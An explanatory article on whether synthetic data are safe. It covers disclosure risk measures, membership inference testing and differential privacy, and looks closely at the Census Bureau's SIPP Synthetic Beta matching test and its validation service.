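# Synthetic Training Data: Do Claims of Safety Survive Adversarial Testing?

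## What counts as safe synthetic data and how the claim is tested

Synthetic data are records or texts produced by a model that has been fitted to real data or prompted with them. A statistical office may publish a file of invented taxpayers whose ages and incomes are correlated much as they are among real taxpayers. A hospital may give a software firm records of invented patients, and an AI developer may train one language model on text written by another. The real records or texts used to make synthetic data are the source data, and the model or procedure that produces the synthetic data is the generator. People who release synthetic data often call them safe to share or to train on, arguing that no row belongs to a real person.

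The idea comes from survey statistics. Donald Rubin had developed multiple imputation, which fills the gaps in a survey by drawing the missing answers several times from a fitted model. In 1993 he proposed treating the answers of everyone the survey had not reached as missing too. As Reiter explains in *Synthetic Data*, the agency draws a fresh random sample from its list of the population and fills in that sample's answers with models fitted to the original survey. It publishes several such files so that analysts can use the differences between them to estimate how uncertain the modelled values are. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed a milder variant that keeps the people surveyed in the file and replaces only some of their answers with modelled values. Statisticians now call Rubin's version fully synthetic data and Little's partially synthetic data. Fully synthetic data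 seemed to promise strong protection because the file need contain no original values. One textbook section, *12.3 Other applications*, credits it with "the obvious advantage of zero disclosure risk", where disclosure means that someone learns something about a person or firm from released data.

*30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) dates the first application to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve Board replaced risky monetary values in its Survey of Consumer Finances. Computer scientists took little interest for another decade. Drechsler and Haensch suspect this was partly because of the privacy standards computer scientists used, the most popular of which set requirements for the released table. Under k-anonymity, for example, every row must share its identifying traits with at least k−1 others, which makes little sense for invented rows. Differential privacy, introduced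 in 2006, instead sets a requirement for the procedure that produces the table, so it can apply to a synthetic data generator. Generative adversarial networks followed in 2014. They pair a neural network that makes fake records with one that tries to tell them from real ones, and they yield synthetic data as a by-product. Rubin had wanted synthetic data to give estimates with valid margins of error, but most computer scientists wanted it for training models.

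### What the word covers

People use "synthetic" for almost any computer-generated data. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, classifies generated data by how much they draw on real data. Arbitrary data, such as a matrix of default values, use nothing from real data. Dummy data use only a description of the columns, as when a programmer fills an age field with evenly spread numbers to test whether a database works. Random data come from a model that a researcher chooses to make a theoretical point, such as showing students how p-values behave when there is no effect. Simulated data combine summaries of real data, such as a mean and a correlation, with expert knowledge. The paper calls data synthetic only if they come from a model estimated on individual real records.

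Turner and colleagues rate the disclosure risk as nil for arbitrary, dummy and random data, low for simulated data, high for synthetic data, and very high when a deep-learning system generates the data. On this scale, the label "synthetic" is closer to a warning than to a reassurance. A file counts as synthetic because it was made using information about individual people, and the open question is how much of that information can be recovered from it.

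Data sets that could all be labelled synthetic differ in how much they reveal about real people, depending on the generator. In a small example from Reiter, the source data has four yes/no variables, which make 16 possible combinations, and exactly one person has the combination (0, 0, 0, 0). The agency generates records by drawing from the 16 combinations in proportion to how often each occurs in the source data. If (0, 0, 0, 0) appears in the release, somebody in the source data must have those values, even though every released row is generated, because the generator could not have produced them otherwise. Drechsler and Haensch describe a worse failure with decision trees. When the generator predicted each variable from all the others, the others could determine its value completely, and the generator risked reproducing most of the original records. By contrast, a generator that keeps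 only a few broad averages can hardly reveal anybody.

### Leakage and drift

Synthetic data can be called safe in two senses. The first is that they do not leak, meaning that a reader of the release learns nothing about a person that depended on that person's record being in the source data. The second is that they have the properties their makers intended and give a model trained on them only the properties intended for it. Any unintended difference in the data or the model is called drift. Neither kind of safety guarantees the other. An exact copy of the source data would leak every record without any drift, and a page of zeros would be useless even though it leaks nothing.

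A loss of privacy or usefulness does not always bring a gain in the other. A generator that shuffles each column of a payroll separately destroys every correlation between columns but still publishes the exact top salary. Turner and colleagues find no general rule that synthetic data offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods of disclosure control. They also warn that overall resemblance to the source data does not guarantee that a given analysis will be correct. Standard errors from synthetic data can be too small, and a generator that reproduces the joint distribution well can still reverse a causal effect. An agency can check a particular result by rerunning the analysis on the confidential source data, which is called validation. But Turner and colleagues point out that if every result needs validation, much of the reason for releasing synthetic data is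 lost.

Yu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a literature review for a Statistics Canada symposium, distinguishes three forms of leakage: identity, attribute and membership disclosure. The invented patients below, all from an invented addiction clinic, show the difference. Assume the clinic never publishes their names.

| Person | Age | Town | Occupation | Treated for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
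| Ana | 34 | Harwick | Teacher | Alcohol |
| Ben | 34 | Harwick | Teacher | Alcohol |
| Carla | 61 | Harwick | Vet | Opioids |
| David | 45 | Penby | Driver | Alcohol |
| Ewa | 29 | Penby | Driver | Cannabis |

Identity disclosure means tying a released row to a known person. Suppose the clinic publishes partially synthetic data in which only the last column is generated. A neighbour who knows that Carla is Harwick's one vet can find her row, even if the drug in it is wrong. In fully synthetic data no row corresponds to hers, so Yu rates this risk as low there. A generated row may still resemble a real patient by coincidence. Yu calls this perceived risk, which involves no real disclosure but threatens an agency that depends on trust.

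Attribute disclosure can occur even when a release contains no record of the person affected. Suppose Ana is a 34-year-old teacher from Harwick, and every record matching that description in a clinic's fully synthetic release shows treatment for alcohol use. A colleague who already knows that she attends the clinic can infer why.

Membership disclosure is the discovery that someone was in the source data. If the fully synthetic file contains a 61-year-old vet from Harwick, that record very likely came from Carla's real one, and her neighbour learns that she is a patient. At this clinic, being a patient is itself the sensitive fact. In other data, membership may be trivial, and Reiter doubts that anyone is harmed when others learn they took part in the American Community Survey. Drechsler and Haensch counter with the example of a survey of prison inmates, where being in the data reveals that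 someone was in prison.

Testers nonetheless rely on membership more than on the other two, because a correct guess about an attribute may come from a general pattern instead of a leak. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer, which changes what people believe about every smoker's health, including smokers who never took part. Whether Carla's record was included, by contrast, is a fact about her record alone. If a release reveals something that could only have come from her record, it must differ from a release made without her, and a membership test tries to detect that difference.

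### The membership game

A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the source data. Researchers study it as a game that involves a coin flip. The version for synthetic data runs as follows.

1. The tester draws source data from some population and picks a target record, say Carla's.
2. A fair coin decides whether the target enters the source data or stays out.
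3. The generator runs on the result and produces a synthetic file.
4. The attacker receives the file and Carla's record, usually with some knowledge of the generator and of the population, and returns a score that should be higher if she was in.
5. The tester compares the guess with the coin and repeats the round, with new coins and new targets, until luck is an unlikely explanation.

The formal experiment in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) trains the model first, then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the attacker about a member of the training set or a fresh draw from the population. One training run is enough for thousands of questions, using members and a holdout (real records from the same population that the generator never saw). The order in the list above requires a run of the generator for each toss, but it isolates what one record changes. *Investigating Membership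 Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) objects to a strong form of that order, in which the attacker knows every record except one. It argues that few real attackers know so much, and that a real data owner trains once, on the only data there are. The objection is fair if the test is meant to predict what a real attacker would manage, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether anything leaks at all.

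The simplest attack on a synthetic dataset measures how close a target record is to its nearest synthetic record, and rates closer targets as more likely to have been in the training data. Stronger attacks train shadow models, which are copies of the generator trained on known data, to learn how including a record changes the synthetic output.

The attacker sets a threshold and labels every record that scores above it a member. The true positive rate is the share of members labeled this way, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members. To avoid picking a threshold, many evaluations report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

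The AUC can mislead because it averages over people, and over thresholds no sensible attacker would use. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, and the first has an AUC of about 0.501, which most readers of a privacy report would take for noise. Yet the first attack leaves one person in a thousand with no protection, while the second is practically useless.

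An attack can also look effective on average yet fail to identify training examples reliably. Carlini and colleagues ran a standard attack on an image classifier, guessing that the pictures the model fitted best were those it had trained on (the "members"). The attack was 60% accurate overall. But of the 1% of guesses with the highest confidence, only 48% were correct, and when the attack was limited to wrongly flagging one in a thousand non-members, it identified no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate, the share of members an attack identifies, at a very low false positive rate. *Finding Connections* (2026), which attacks synthetic versions of linked tables, uses this as its main measure, at false positive rates of zero, 0.1% and 1%, and treats AUC as secondary.

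The choice of measure can change the verdict on the same file. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) reports on a synthetic health file, generated from the Nexoid dataset, that looks good on average, with an attack AUC of 0.554 and an accuracy of about 54%. At a false positive rate of one in a million, however, the attack's true positive rate was more than a hundred times the false positive rate. That still identifies at most one member in a thousand. The false positive rate also needs caution, because a tester can measure a rate of one in a million directly only with a million or more non-members, and must otherwise rely on a fitted curve.

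Even this measure is an average over members. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd system called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person is in the data and 0 if not. That person has no privacy. But across a dataset of 50,000 people, the attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by no more than 1/50,000, and adding more people makes the system look even safer. They recommend planting canaries, artificial records built to resemble the most vulnerable real ones, and measuring the attack on those alone. This advice seems sound for synthetic data, since the people most at risk are those like Carla, whom few others resemble.

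### Differential privacy

All these tests depend on the attack somebody thought of. Differential privacy is a property of the generator that holds against every attack. Take two sets of source data, D and D′, that differ by the presence of one record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

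For synthetic data, the output is the whole synthetic file. The inequality requires that adding or removing one person make no file, or set of files, more than e^ε times as likely. This must hold for all possible source data, not only the data the agency owns. The ordinary generators described so far do not meet this requirement, so private ones add calibrated noise at some stage. The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the file, but it weakens with each further release from the same source data. Two releases, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only ε = 2.

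What a given ε means for Carla follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the attacker starts from even odds that she was in the source data. Seeing the file can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so they end no higher than e^ε to 1. As a probability, that is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)).

At ε = 0.1, the attacker's certainty can rise from 50% to at most about 52%. The maximum is about 73% at ε = 1, 99.3% at ε = 5, and 99.995% at ε = 10. Kazan and colleagues prove that, for any prior probability p, the maximum is p / (p + (1−p)e^(−ε)). *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) derives a bound of the same form for an attacker guessing a sensitive attribute. A low prior gives little protection when ε is large. An attacker who starts with a 1% belief that Carla is in the data can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but up to 99.6% at ε = 10.

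These ceilings hold even against an attacker who knows every other record and all of Carla's details, so most real attackers would stay below them. They also apply to the pure form of the definition, whereas many systems use an approximate form, which adds a small quantity δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kazan and colleagues show that the pure guarantee does not necessarily hold with probability 1−δ under the approximate form, though they prove a somewhat weaker statement of the same kind.

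There is no settled answer on how small ε should be. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note that the literature recommends values below 1 but that practice often exceeds them. Aerni and colleagues mention deployments at around 50, where the upper limit on an attacker's success is practically 100%. Pathiraja and Reiter suggest that the agency first decide how much a release may improve an attacker's odds, perhaps no more than doubling them where taking part gave nothing away beforehand, and then calculate ε from that limit.

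A number that needs this much interpretation is easy to oversell. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the official US guidance on judging such claims. When the standards institute NIST announced it, it gave the example of a vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, which differential privacy does not guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the odds of any given output. It does not stop anyone from learning general facts, such as the link between smoking and cancer. It also does not address drift, which the added noise can make worse.

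### Lower and upper bounds

A successful attack puts a lower bound on the size of a leak, because it has already exploited that much, while a proof puts an upper bound on the leak that holds for any attack.

An attack's results can be checked against a vendor's claimed ε. Under pure differential privacy, the true positive rate for any one record cannot exceed e^ε times the false positive rate. Suppose that over many runs of a generator, an attack detects a canary 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 100, so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If the vendor claimed ε = 1, either the proof is wrong or the software has a bug. If the attack had failed, that would not have supported the vendor's claim, because a weak attack can fail even against an unsafe generator.

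A good evaluation at least shows that its attack can succeed. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested a release that contained no exact match with any of its 9,000 training records. According to the paper, the absence of matches does not establish protection, although agencies have long run matching tests before a release. It therefore added two controls. In the first, the attack scored an AUC of 1 on a plain copy of the training data. In the second, a classifier was trained on scrambled labels, so there was nothing to find. On the real release, the mean AUC over twenty splits was 0.498, with a standard deviation of 0.029. This is a properly conducted null result, and it makes wholesale copying very unlikely. But the attack test used only 993 members, and one fully exposed person among them would change the AUC by roughly a thousandth, which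 is far too little to detect given that spread.

Stronger attacks have found leakage that other tests missed. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences for image classifiers, all of which had passed their designers' own membership tests. They adapted their attacks to each defence, targeted the most vulnerable records, and found that the earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by a factor of about ten. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating private synthetic data in education, accordingly describes its nearest-neighbour attack as a screening test, not as proof that the data is safe from all attacks.

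Upper bounds, by contrast, can overstate the risk. The best defence in the comparison by Aerni and colleagues was a differentially private training method with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, yet it resisted their attacks better than the other five defences at similar accuracy. So a large ε is not evidence of a leak. If a generator has a proof at ε = 10 and an attack on it does no better than guessing, the risk to Carla may be anything from negligible to nearly total, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

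## The SIPP Synthetic Beta: the matching test before release

The US Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta has no differential privacy guarantee, so the evidence for its safety comes from attacks that the Bureau's own staff ran before releasing it. The file links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), to tax records of earnings and Social Security records of retirement and disability benefits. According to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page, staff tested the file extensively and determined that the probability of linking one of its records to an actual person was "negligible". Outside researchers can apply for a copy, and the Bureau checks only whether the file holds the variables they need.

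The Bureau had long published the survey answers, without names, for anyone to use. If it released the same answers with earnings attached, an intruder could match the two files and add decades of income to a record that already described someone's family, health and work. Abowd, Stinson and Benedetto (2006) recount in the *Final Report to the Social Security Administration* that a committee from four federal agencies first considered adding a few survey variables to the real earnings and benefit records. The committee could add so few without risking the confidentiality of the existing public files that it agreed to try synthetic data instead.

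### Drawing one variable at a time

A file with more than a hundred variables has a joint distribution too large to write down directly. Sequential synthesis breaks it into a series of smaller models. *Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which starts with one variable and then models each further variable given those already drawn. The following example uses three variables and invented numbers.

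1. The generator draws an age from the distribution of ages in the source data, say 52.
2. A model fitted to the source data gives the share of people with a degree at each age. At 52 the share is 30%, and a random draw with those odds makes this person a graduate.
3. Another model predicts earnings from age and degree. For a 52-year-old graduate it predicts $60,000, with a typical spread of $20,000, and the generator draws $47,300.

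The generated record is a 52-year-old graduate who earns $47,300. Over many records, graduates will out-earn others by about the right amount, because the earnings model used the degree as an input. Any relationship between variables that the models omit is lost. In a trial on Scottish census records, Raab and colleagues at first generated married people under 16 and had to add a rule to prevent it.

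Unlike a record made this way, each record in the SIPP file is based on a particular real person. As Abowd and colleagues describe the 2006 version, the generator replaces each respondent's values with draws from models that take the respondent's other real values as inputs. Suppose a respondent is a 52-year-old graduate who earns $60,000. The generator draws her new age from a model for graduates earning $60,000, her new degree status from a model for 52-year-olds earning $60,000, and her new earnings from a model for 52-year-old graduates. All three published values are generated, but each depends on two real facts about her. The exception is a variable that makes sense only given another, such as a second marriage, which the generator creates only for someone to whom it has already given a first.

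The 2006 version had 616 variables to model, most of them earnings, and the staff fitted separate models to different groups of people. They filled the gaps in the source data four times, which took about two months on two 64-processor computers, and then generated four synthetic files from each completed version, making 16 in all. The version released in 2010 kept the real values of three variables: gender, the first marriage linking two respondents, and the type of Social Security benefit.

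The Bureau has changed its label for the product. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta* (2013) describes version 5.0 as "partially synthetic", while *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* describes its successor as "fully synthetic". Neither label establishes how exposed a respondent is. A matching test depends on each generated record having one real source, which an intruder can try to find.

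### The matching test

Before releasing version 5.0 in 2010, staff reported a matching test to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which decides whether a file can be released. They had compared one of the 16 synthetic files with the confidential linked file, called the Gold Standard. The Gold Standard contains the same survey answers as the public files, so it stands in for the best information an intruder could have. The test had four steps.

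1. Staff divided both files into couples, single women and single men, since an intruder could see these real values too. Each linked couple counted as one record.
2. They cut each group into blocks of about 10,000 records. They knew which synthetic record came from which person, and used that knowledge to keep the two in the same block.
3. For each real record, they computed the distance to every synthetic record in its block, using 163 variables.
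4. They declared the nearest synthetic record a match and checked whether it was the right one. They did the same for the second and third nearest.

They measured distance in four ways. If α is a real record and β a synthetic one, the general formula is

d(α, β) = (α − β)ᵀ [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]⁻¹ (α − β),

where A and B are the real and synthetic blocks. The matrix in the middle weights the variables, giving less weight to those on which a person's two records tend to differ widely and allowing for variables that move together. The full version, a Mahalanobis distance, needs the covariance between people's real and synthetic values, which nobody could compute without already knowing the true matches. A feasible version sets that covariance to zero. The raw Euclidean version drops the weights and adds up squared differences, so that a gap of $1,000 counts a million times as much as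 a different answer to a yes-or-no question. The standardised Euclidean version puts all variables on a common scale first.

The Board's two standards were that the percentage of true matches should not be "excessively large", though it set no number, and that true matches should make up close to half of the matches an intruder declares. Abowd and colleagues explain that the first keeps correct matches rare and the second keeps an intruder unsure which ones are correct. Read literally, the second standard is one that a file with almost no true matches would fail. Benedetto and Stinson (2015), in *Disclosure Review Board Memo*, state it as "close to one-half or smaller", which is surely what the Board meant.

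The second standard suits the Bureau's record-linking software, which the staff had also used in 2006. It scores each pair of records by how much more often true pairs agree on a variable than false pairs. A person's real and synthetic records agreed on Hispanic origin 89% of the time, but two unrelated records agreed 82% of the time, so agreement added only ln(0.888/0.818), or 0.08, to the score. The software does not have to declare a match when the score is low. Distance matching always declares the nearest record a match, so the share of declared matches that are true equals the match rate. Abowd and colleagues therefore checked whether the second and third nearest records were right about as often as the nearest. If they were, an intruder would have little reason to trust the nearest.

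The table shows how often the nearest record was the true match in 2010. The last three columns come from a harsher run in which staff also gave the attacker each person's entire earnings history.

| Distance measure | Couples | Single women | Single men | Couples, with earnings | Single women, with earnings | Single men, with earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis | 0.54% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.68% | 0.61% | 0.70% |
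| Feasible Mahalanobis | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.56% | 0.62% |
| Raw Euclidean | 0.24% | 1.96% | 1.64% | 4.22% | 8.11% | 7.52% |
| Standardised Euclidean | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.31% |
| Guessing | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

(Anyone who looks up the memo will find the earnings results printed as Table 5, although its text calls them table 3.)

Staff also tested an attacker who could link a person's records across all 16 synthetic files and average them. The highest match rate fell to 0.13%, even though averaging might be expected to cancel the random part of each draw and make the source record easier to identify. According to staff, the rate fell because averaging moves both the false candidates and the true one closer to the target.

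### Why the match rate exceeds guessing

An intruder who picked a record at random from a block of 10,000 would be right 0.01% of the time. The lowest rate in the test was about four times that. The highest was about 200 times the random rate without earnings histories and more than 800 times with them. At the highest rate, the nearest record was the right one for roughly 15,000 of 183,000 single women.

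If the generator had used only the plain sequential procedure, starting from gender and marital link, these rates should have been close to guessing, because a synthetic record would have had no more in common with its supposed source than with anyone else in the block. The gap shows that the synthetic records kept information about the individuals behind them. Some of the gap may have come from the benefit type, which was still real in 2010. But Benedetto and Stinson tested version 6.0, in which only gender and the marital link were real, and the nearest record was still the true match in 0.03% to 0.26% of cases, about three to 28 times the rate for guessing. This is probably because the generator used each person's real values as inputs when generating her new ones.

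The Bureau nonetheless judged the risk extremely small, with good reason. Even in the worst case, more than nine in ten declared matches were wrong. A real intruder could not have built blocks that always contained the correct match, and would have had to search all 183,000 single women at once. Few people have anyone else's complete earnings history. Even a correct match would lead only to a nameless record in the public survey file, so the intruder would need another source to identify the person. The staff claimed only that an intruder could not be confident enough in any match to use it, not that the records were free of personal information.

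That argument depends on true and false matches looking alike, and the 2010 results give some reason to doubt that they do. The staff pointed out that in the main test, the second-nearest record was often nearly as likely to be right as the nearest. This changed sharply for couples once the staff added earnings histories. Under the raw Euclidean measure, the nearest record was right 4.22% of the time and the second-nearest 0.03%, a ratio of about 140 to 1. The couples therefore seem to fall into a small group whose true records stand out clearly and a large group whose true records are hard to distinguish from the others. An intruder who could tell which group a couple belonged to, perhaps because the nearest record was much closer than the next, could be far more confident of a match than the 4% average suggests. The staff did not report testing this.

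The test also did not use the strongest possible attack. The staff expected the full Mahalanobis distance to find the most matches, since it used information no intruder could have. But with earnings histories included, the raw Euclidean distance, which they called their least informed strategy, found 13 times as many matches among single women. It probably did well because dollar amounts dominate it, and these seem to have kept the most information about their sources. If a cruder measure could beat the one meant to be the upper limit, a better-designed one might beat both. The 2015 test found much lower rates, but it used summaries of earnings, such as lifetime averages, and did not repeat the run with full histories.

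### What the test left out

The matching test assumes that the target is in the file, so it cannot show whether an outsider could discover that someone took part in the survey. To measure this risk, called membership disclosure, the Bureau would have needed to run the generator with and without particular people, or to compare respondents with a holdout.

It also reported averages for three very large groups. In the 2010 version, 144 combinations of gender, marital link and benefit type had ten or fewer people each, 399 people in all. Staff reasoned that an intruder would not know someone's benefit type, but they ran the averaging test partly because such small groups might help an intruder link the 16 files. They gave no separate match rate for those 399 people, and even if a matching method had identified all of them, the overall rate would have risen by only about a tenth of a percentage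 point. By version 6.0, the Bureau was generating the benefit type too, which removed the problem by leaving no group smaller than 100,000.

Finally, the test used four distance formulas, all fixed in advance. An attacker today could train a model on copies of the generator to learn which traces of a person survive. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance in the Survey of Income and Program Participation* (2024) describes attacks that infer membership, guess sensitive attributes or try to reconstruct the source data, many of which need only the released file. It cites a study of synthetic health data in which records with a one-to-one link to real people were highly vulnerable to membership attacks, while records drawn afresh from a model were only marginally vulnerable. The SIPP records also have a one-to-one link to real people. The panel concluded that traditional synthesis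 "may no longer be sufficient for privacy protection". Its evidence came from attacks on other data, so it justifies retesting the SIPP file but doesn't prove that the file leaks more than the Bureau found.

### Measuring attribute disclosure

An intruder can learn a person's income without finding her record, for example if the ten synthetic records nearest to her all show earnings of about $60,000. Agencies have separate measures for this risk, two of which Yu describes in the Statistics Canada review.

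The correct attribution probability asks how often a simple lookup would succeed. The attacker knows some facts about a person, such as age, town and occupation, and finds all the synthetic records that share them. The score is the proportion of those records that also show the person's true sensitive value:

CAP = (synthetic records with the known facts and the true sensitive value) / (synthetic records with the known facts).

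Suppose a synthetic release contains eight 34-year-old teachers from Harwick, six treated for alcohol use and two for opioid use. Ana, the 34-year-old Harwick teacher whom the invented clinic treated for alcohol use, would score 6/8, or 0.75. In the source data, only Ana and Ben fit the description, and both were treated for alcohol use, so her score there is 2/2, or 1. Yu suggests comparing the average score across everyone in the synthetic file with the average in the source data, which is the highest risk the agency could run.

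The score is easy to compute, and the attacker needs to know nothing about the generator. But it does not show where the information came from. If three quarters of patients at every clinic come for alcohol, Ana's colleague learns nothing beyond common knowledge from a score of 0.75. The score also works badly for unusual people. If the release contains no 61-year-old vet from Harwick, Carla's score is 0 divided by 0, and the agency must decide whether to count her as safe or leave her out. If it contains one, and that record shows opioids, her score is 1, but this would barely change an average over thousands of patients. Yu makes the same complaint about outliers in business data, where a chain as large as Walmart stands out from every other grocery store.

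The Bayesian measure that Reiter and his co-authors developed starts from what the attacker believed beforehand. For each possible value y of the target's sensitive attribute, the attacker works out how likely the generator would have been to produce this release if y were true, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y | release) = P(release | y) · P(y) / Σ P(release | y′) · P(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible values y′. The calculation also takes in whatever the attacker knows about the generator and the other records. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an 80% chance that the clinic treated Carla for alcohol and a 20% chance that it treated her for opioids. If the release is six times as likely when the true answer is opioids, the probability of opioids becomes (6 × 0.2) / (6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8), or 60%. The neighbour's best guess changes from wrong to right. The agency gives each person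 a 1 if the attacker's best guess is correct and a 0 if it is not, and averages the results.

Reiter and his co-authors recommend assuming that the attacker knows the sensitive value of everyone except the target. They concede that this is often unrealistic, but with all the other records fixed, any change in the attacker's belief comes from the target's own record. The lookup score lacks this benefit. Yu considers the method impractical as it stands, partly because it compares releasing the file with withholding it, and an agency that needs a synthetic file would not withhold it. That objection seems weak, since an agency can learn from the comparison whatever it intends to do. The amount of computation is a stronger objection. For a file like the SIPP Synthetic Beta, someone would have to calculate the probability of the entire release under each possible value of the target's sensitive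 variable, person by person. Raab and colleagues noted in 2016 that measures for finding the most exposed individual records could not yet handle data as complex as theirs.

Yu proposes using the two scores together, with the lookup score as a lower bound on the risk and the Bayesian score as an upper bound. The agency must still decide how much risk is too much. Yu's review, published in 2025, found little consensus on thresholds for any of the measures, and no way to convert a score on one into a score on another. One group of researchers uses a limit of 0.2 for membership attacks, measured by F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of members found. Yu saw no sign that others had adopted it. The limit also means little without a baseline. If half the people tested are members, an attacker who accuses everyone is right half the time and finds every member,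 which gives an F1 of 0.67 with no information. The Disclosure Review Board's wording, "excessively large", makes it clear that its limit is a matter of judgement.

### Precautions and apparent breaches

Without agreed limits, agencies try to reduce what the generator can reveal. Yu recommends altering the source data first, by rounding numbers, merging small categories and capping extreme values, so that a salary of $4 million becomes "over $500,000". Some generators use decision trees, which sort the source records into groups of similar people and draw new values from within each final group. The agency can also set a minimum size for these groups, because a value drawn from a group of one would be that person's real value.

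Other precautions deal with perceived risk, the risk that someone will mistake a chance resemblance for a real record. This worried the board of the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census answers to records of births, deaths and illness. Before the board would let researchers take synthetic extracts away, Raab and colleagues agreed to label every file "false data" and to delete any record with a combination of values that was unique in both the synthetic and the real data. They also asked permission to give each user only one synthetic file, since several files from the same source reveal more than a single file does.

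Raab, McCall and Cavin, in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (2025), argue that false information about someone can do as much harm as true information, both to the person and to the agency. They consider labelling probably the most important check. They want the word "synthetic" in the file name and a marker such as "synth_" on every variable, so that the warning stays with the file if somebody passes it on. Their other checks cover disclosure, whether the file has the same structure as the real one, and whether its documentation explains the differences.

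They wrote these checks for low-fidelity files, which do not preserve the relationships between variables. The agency makes the safest of these files from published lists of codes and ranges, without using the confidential data, and the least safe by drawing each column separately from the real values. NHS England offers files of this general kind for hospital records, and Research Data Scotland offers them for the 2001 and 2011 censuses. Researchers use them to write and test code while they wait for access to the real data. Because the columns are unrelated, a file may contain patients diagnosed after their deaths, unless the agency replaces the date of death with the length of survival before generating the file.

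Even these files can leak personal information. If only one person has a particular exact income or county of birth, a row with that value shows that they are in the data even if everything else in the row is random. Raab, McCall and Cavin recommend rounding such values and merging categories with very few people. One of their referees pointed out that if the agency removes a rare category from the synthetic file after generating it, a reader may infer from the gap that somebody was in that category. It is safer to merge the categories in the source data first.

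Users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta want to know how earnings relate to marriage, disability and retirement, so a low-fidelity file could not replace it. Raab (2023), in *Methods to control disclosure risk of synthetic data created by National Statistics Agencies*, argues that low-fidelity and differentially private files resemble the real data too little for many purposes. She suggests that agencies instead combine older methods, such as rounding and merging, with repeated adjustments to the generator until the file passes a measure of disclosure risk. The agency would still have to choose the passing score.

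## The SIPP Synthetic Beta: results checked against the confidential file

Census Bureau staff used the matching test to look for leaks, not to check whether the SIPP Synthetic Beta gives researchers the right answers. The Bureau and the two agencies that supply the tax and benefit records offer "no guarantee of the validity" of unchecked results for any research purpose. The Bureau urges researchers not to publish anything from the synthetic file until its staff have validated the results on the confidential Gold Standard file.

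### How validation works

1. A researcher applies for access, downloads the four synthetic files and writes a program in SAS or Stata, two statistics packages, that runs on them without errors.
2. The researcher adapts the output to the Bureau's disclosure rules, for example by rounding the estimates, and lists the requested results in a memo.
3. Bureau staff check the request and send a link for uploading the program and the synthetic results.
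4. Staff run the program on the confidential file. If it fails there, they return it for correction.
5. Staff review the output for anything that might expose a respondent, such as a result based on too few people, and email the cleared results to the researcher.

The researcher never sees a confidential record. A simple request with clean code can take as little as seven business days, but the Bureau processes uploads only twice a month and promises no deadline. In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty, two Bureau economists who used to support the service, recall that staff vetted and ran every program by hand. They say programs often broke because of a missing component or a different software version.

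Validation is a second way information can leave the confidential file. Someone who pooled enough cleared results might identify a respondent or even reconstruct a record. The Bureau limits how much output each project can request, which protects respondents and saves staff time. The matching test covered only the synthetic file, so it did not measure this risk.

The service still appears to be running. In July 2025 the Bureau was offering it free, "as resources permit". In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, prohibited the Bureau from protecting its statistics by adding random values, known as noise infusion. The order does not mention synthetic data, but the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classes it as noise infusion. The ban covers only new products. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*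 (2026) reports that the Bureau's rules still allow synthetic data for developing code that staff will later run on real data, and Brookings' *What’s the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process as exempt. A new version would probably have to remain a tool for preparing analyses, which is how the Bureau already presents the file.

### How often the two files agree

In *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, Stanley and Totty (2024) ran the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential files. They compared more than 500 statistics on over ten topics, all involving earnings.

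They studied version 7, released in 2018, whereas the 2010 matching test covered version 5.0. The version 7 generator drew each new value using only the synthetic values it had already drawn for that record, and no longer used the respondent's other real values. This probably weakened the link between a synthetic record and its source, but it also let errors in early variables spread to later ones. The 2010 match rates and the version 7 accuracy figures therefore describe different files.

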